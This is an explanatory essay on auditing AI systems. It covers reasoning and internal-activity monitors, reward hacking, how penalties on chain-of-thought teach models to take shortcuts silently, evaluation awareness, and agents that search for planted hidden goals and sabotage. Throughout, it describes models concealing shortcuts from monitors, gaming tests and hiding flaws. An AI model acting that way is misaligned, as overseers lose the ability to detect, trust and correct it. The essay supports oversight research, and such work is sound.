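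A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could remove only non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the review's findings depended on the removed material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

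Better access would not give reviewers an agreed standard for judging AI risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" this risk is therefore premature. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with such a standard, but AI companies make no standardized claims about safety, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An outside reviewer can still check narrower claims, such as what share of an agent's actions a monitor reads or how many planted problems reach a person.

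### Monitors that look inside the model

Monitors that read text depend on agents writing down what they are doing and why. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

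Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the calculations inside models. It has found it difficult to explain them completely, but has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, although the team wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Internal monitors could still be useful as an additional check. If a text-based monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and an internal one misses 40%, together they miss only 4%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But two monitors would raise more false alarms than one, and both might miss harm done by an agent that misunderstands its task.

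## Auditing AI systems that are trained on the results

A supplier caught cheating in an audit decides how to react, but when an audit catches an AI model cheating, its developer can use the finding to retrain it. Retraining may remove the problem, or it may produce a model that passes the audit and still cheats, even if neither the developer nor the model intends this.

### How a penalty can reward concealment

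Developers train models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can sometimes get a high score with a shortcut that leaves the task undone, such as writing code that prints the answers the tests check for. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Suppose an attempt earns one point if it passes the tests, and loses one if a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flags a shortcut. The numbers in this table are invented:

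| Behaviour | Passes the tests | Flagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than an openly described shortcut, as the developer intended, but a silent shortcut scores highest. Honest work would score highest only if the monitor flagged more than 70% of silent shortcuts. The model can learn to take shortcuts silently without knowing that there is a monitor, because its reasoning varies between attempts and training reinforces the versions that avoid a flag.

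### Google's accidental experiment

Google made this mistake in a real training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which measure three different things:

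| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model wrote about shortcuts 61% less often, but this does not show that it took fewer. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Words about hacking may have fallen much further because the model used fewer of them per shortcut, or because it stopped writing about shortcuts that it considered and rejected. A developer who only counted suspicious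 words would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline in such wording, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google uses the result to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

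OpenAI had already studied the same problem in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), named after the "chain of thought" that a model writes before it answers. The paper reports that monitoring this reasoning can reveal far more reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor to the training score improved the agents at first, but under stronger pressure they learned to hide their intent. The blogger thezvi recounts this in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, whose title refers to training a model on the same measure that is supposed to detect its misbehaviour.

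A developer can agree with this rule and still break it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to Anthropic's scoring software in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and a separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes for one of them. Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models.

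Redwood thinks that someone who inspected 100 random examples of the scoring software's input would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of examples contain the reasoning, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is above 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance is below 1%. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a stored attempt, scoring the attempt again, and checking whether the score changes. This method suits rare errors better because software can do it on a large scale.

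### Learning the test or the reasons behind it

Training can also spoil a test of behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test that places models in fictional situations where they can pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

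| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

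In the last kind of example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. These conversations looked quite unlike the test, where the AI itself could break rules or avoid oversight to reach a goal. They still worked as well as 28 times that amount of test-like material.

The researchers then ran an automated audit covering a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included test-like situations, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like situations. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases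 risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that reasons help, because the situations were of the same kind. It is less clear why the advice carried over to the broader audit. The advice differed from the test-like examples in both its situations and its reasoning, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits.

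Other results support the idea that a model can learn something broader than its training examples. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could then learn different values, depending on the documents used. An auditor therefore can't tell what a model has learned just by looking at the examples of good behaviour.

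### Where the comparison with organizations fails

The firms in Ecuador also satisfied a check without serving its purpose when they matched the tax authority's revenue figure and then raised their costs. The Chilean officials did the same when they avoided the procedure with the most checks.

But the firms and officials understood something about the check and chose how to respond. In the experiments with Claude, the developer chose the training examples, and the model did not need to work out what the auditors wanted. Penalties and random audits can deter an organization, but they cannot prevent adaptation that results from training.

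The developer also has remedies that a tax authority lacks. It can keep a test out of training, save a copy of the model before each change, and return to that copy if the model learns the wrong lesson. It can also measure which parts of training make a behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for doing this.

A developer that wants to release a model has a motive to train it until it passes the audit. A capable model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Redwood warns that training on artificial temptations can increase this awareness, because the model may learn what such tests look like instead of why giving in to temptation is wrong.

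### Agents that search for planted flaws

Before releasing a model, a developer can carry out an *alignment audit*, a search for goals or habits that the model should not have. Researchers can check how well such audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Anthropic, for example, trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four human teams to investigate it. People can attempt each test only once before they know the answer, but a company can run an AI auditor on it many times.

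In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers tested three such agents:

- An investigator talked to the model with the hidden goal, searched its training data and examined its internal activity. It found the goal in 13% of runs. When the researchers pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.
- Another agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it.
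- A third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 out of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts that it produced.

The investigator often fixated on an early theory, which limits the benefit of pooling runs. If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time, but runs that fixate on the same wrong theory are not independent. Even if one run finds the goal, something still has to pick the right answer from the wrong ones. The researchers also used the hidden-goal puzzle while developing the investigator, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

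A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), followed in March 2026. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a freely available model, and trained every version not to confess if asked. One version, for instance, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator agent found the planted behaviour in about 37% of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in more than 50% with the best additional tools.

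These tools had another model write many varied prompts, which helped expose behaviours that appear only in certain situations. One tool had the flattering model itself write messages that a user might send. Some were written as if by Anthropic employees, and the model's replies to these revealed the flattery.

The success rates don't measure false positives. The agent could submit up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. If it always made ten guesses, a 37% success rate would mean that only about 4% of them were correct. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the test does not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Both kinds of error matter in a real audit, where the developer has to investigate each guess and doesn't know if there is anything to find.

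Anthropic included clean models in a smaller test in January 2026. Researchers had trained three of five models to sabotage Anthropic's work, and a human auditor and an automated agent examined all five and had to predict which ones. Anthropic concluded that its audit can catch an overt saboteur, but researchers had not trained these models to hide. The test was also so small that someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing all of them.

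By late 2026, Anthropic regularly used automated audits in its research and had released some of the tools, including Petri, in which AI agents create situations to test another model, and Bloom, which generates tests for a chosen behaviour. A January update to Petri added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make tests harder to recognize. In March, researchers gave the auditing agent resources from real use and measured how easily its transcripts could be distinguished from real ones. Models are less likely to recognize a realistic test, but developers can still spoil it by training on it.

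### People who audit with AI agents

People can supply judgement that automated auditors lack, but these tools also influence what people look for. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to try to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for example by giving dangerous advice or inventing facts about a product. Each person worked both with and without AI agents to help.

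One agent suggested three messages to send to the assistant and explained the idea behind each. After the conversation, another agent flagged possible failures and a third drafted a report. The auditors decided which messages to send, whether each flag was right and what to change in the report.

The average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. Auditors also tried a wider range of attacks. The agents suggested attacks based on twelve strategies, such as claiming to be a professional or hiding a false claim about a product in a question, and many people would not have thought of all twelve.

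But the suggestions could also narrow what auditors tried next. Follow-up suggestions built on the assistant's latest reply, so someone who kept accepting them could pursue one line of attack and never return to another idea. A list of twelve strategies also offers little help in finding a flaw that none of them would expose. An audit team could ask people to write down and try a few ideas of their own before seeing any suggestions, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

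Auditors often accepted the flags and draft reports with few changes. They may have relied on the agents too much, or the agents may usually have been right. The shopping assistant and the auditing agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered as well as which attacks had succeeded. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves and to repeat successful attacks after a fix. Repeating an attack checks whether the fix works on that attack, but a developer that trained on it needs different attacks to find out whether the underlying problem is gone.

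### Keeping some tests out of training

A *held-out* test is one that the developer never uses for training. Suppose 100 models have a hidden problem and a test catches 80 of them. The developer retrains those 80 on cases like the ones in the test. This removes the problem in 40 of them, but the other 40 learn only to behave well in situations like the test. Repeating the test would then find nothing, although 60 models still have the problem. A held-out test that catches 80% of problems would flag about 48 of them.

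A held-out test becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each of which misbehaves 5% of the time, and tests each on 100 cases. There is a 53% chance that at least one version will, by luck, misbehave in at most one case. If the developer picks the version with the best score, it will think it has found an improvement. The developer needs fresh cases to measure how often the chosen version misbehaves.

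The developer should therefore record every use of a held-out test, including uses that only influenced a choice between versions. It can give the test to a separate team that tells the training team as little as possible. It also has to be careful about what it publishes, because details of the test may end up in later models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the test.

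When a held-out test finds a serious problem, the developer should still look for the cause, such as a training task that rewards the behaviour, and fix that. If it uses the test cases to develop the fix, it needs new ones to judge the result. Maintaining good held-out tests therefore takes a lot of work, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to reuse an old one.

### What outside auditors can withhold and what they need to see

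An outside auditor can keep tests from the developer more reliably than an internal team can. But the developer needs evidence to correct or dispute a finding. The auditor could describe the type of problem and share some of the transcripts, while saving tests set in quite different situations for the next version. Similarly, a tax authority could ask a firm to correct its return before showing it the authority's figure.

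Some developers already let outsiders test their models. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models. A rival has the necessary expertise, but it could gain from a damaging report, or go easy on the other company because it expects the same in return.

Access to a model's internal activity can help an outside auditor, although the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, tools for examining a model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding its hidden goal. In *AuditBench*, tools that used the model's internals did worse overall than varied prompts. They helped mainly with easier cases, sometimes by a large margin. For one group of models that subtly opposed AI regulation, a tool that translates internal activity into text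 raised the success rate from 0% to 88%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with effective tools did not always audit well. The agents often used an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or followed a false lead. An outside auditor therefore needs enough time and computing power to use its access well. Developers should also avoid training on what these tools detect, since Redwood warns that this makes the tools less reliable, just as training on written reasoning makes that reasoning less reliable.

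Training records may be as valuable to an auditor as the model's internals. An outside auditor could use a random sample of the scoring software's inputs to check whether the developer had trained on the model's reasoning or on a test that it describes as held out. Financial auditors similarly test a company's internal controls instead of relying only on its final figures. The outside auditor also needs to confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer releases, because further training could change the results.

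### Who pays the auditor

When an AI developer pays for its own audit, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as an accounting firm paid by the company it audits. The conflict may be worse in AI because there are so few large developers. If an evaluator's income comes equally from five developers, it would lose 20% of that income if one left after a critical report, whereas an audit firm with 500 similar clients would lose 0.2%. Even in a large audit firm, however, a partner's career may depend on a single client.

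Financial auditing has some protection against this pressure. Many companies must have an audit by law, so they can replace a strict auditor but can't go without one. Regulators inspect auditors' work, and investors may sue if an auditor misses a fraud. An AI auditor would be harder to hold responsible, because there is no agreed standard for how much a competent audit should find. Where an outside audit is voluntary, the developer can also stop commissioning it.

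An auditor that refuses a developer's money is still not fully independent if it needs the developer's permission to see the model, its training records or the results of internal tests. The developer can influence the review by limiting this access. METR's first review of Anthropic relied only on the company's own report.

Close cooperation between evaluators and AI developers can create another conflict of interest. Apollo Research evaluates AI models, offers a monitoring tool, and has announced a pilot of "embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. Its December 2026 paper on training has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties can give evaluators knowledge they could not get from outside, and the ties are not evidence of bias. But rules restrict what else financial auditors may sell to a company they audit, because an auditor may hesitate to criticize a valuable customer or its own earlier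 work.

Alternatively, all large developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. A developer then couldn't hire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and protection from political pressure. It would also need legal power to demand access, or developers could still decide what the auditors see.

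The fund could also test the auditors. A developer could make copies of a model, plant a flaw in some of them, and let the public body send both kinds to an auditor without saying which is which. The body could stop hiring auditors who often miss the flaws or report flaws in clean copies. This would be harder to do with a real company's accounts. The body would have to use new flaws each time, because auditors whose income depends on the test could also learn to pass it.
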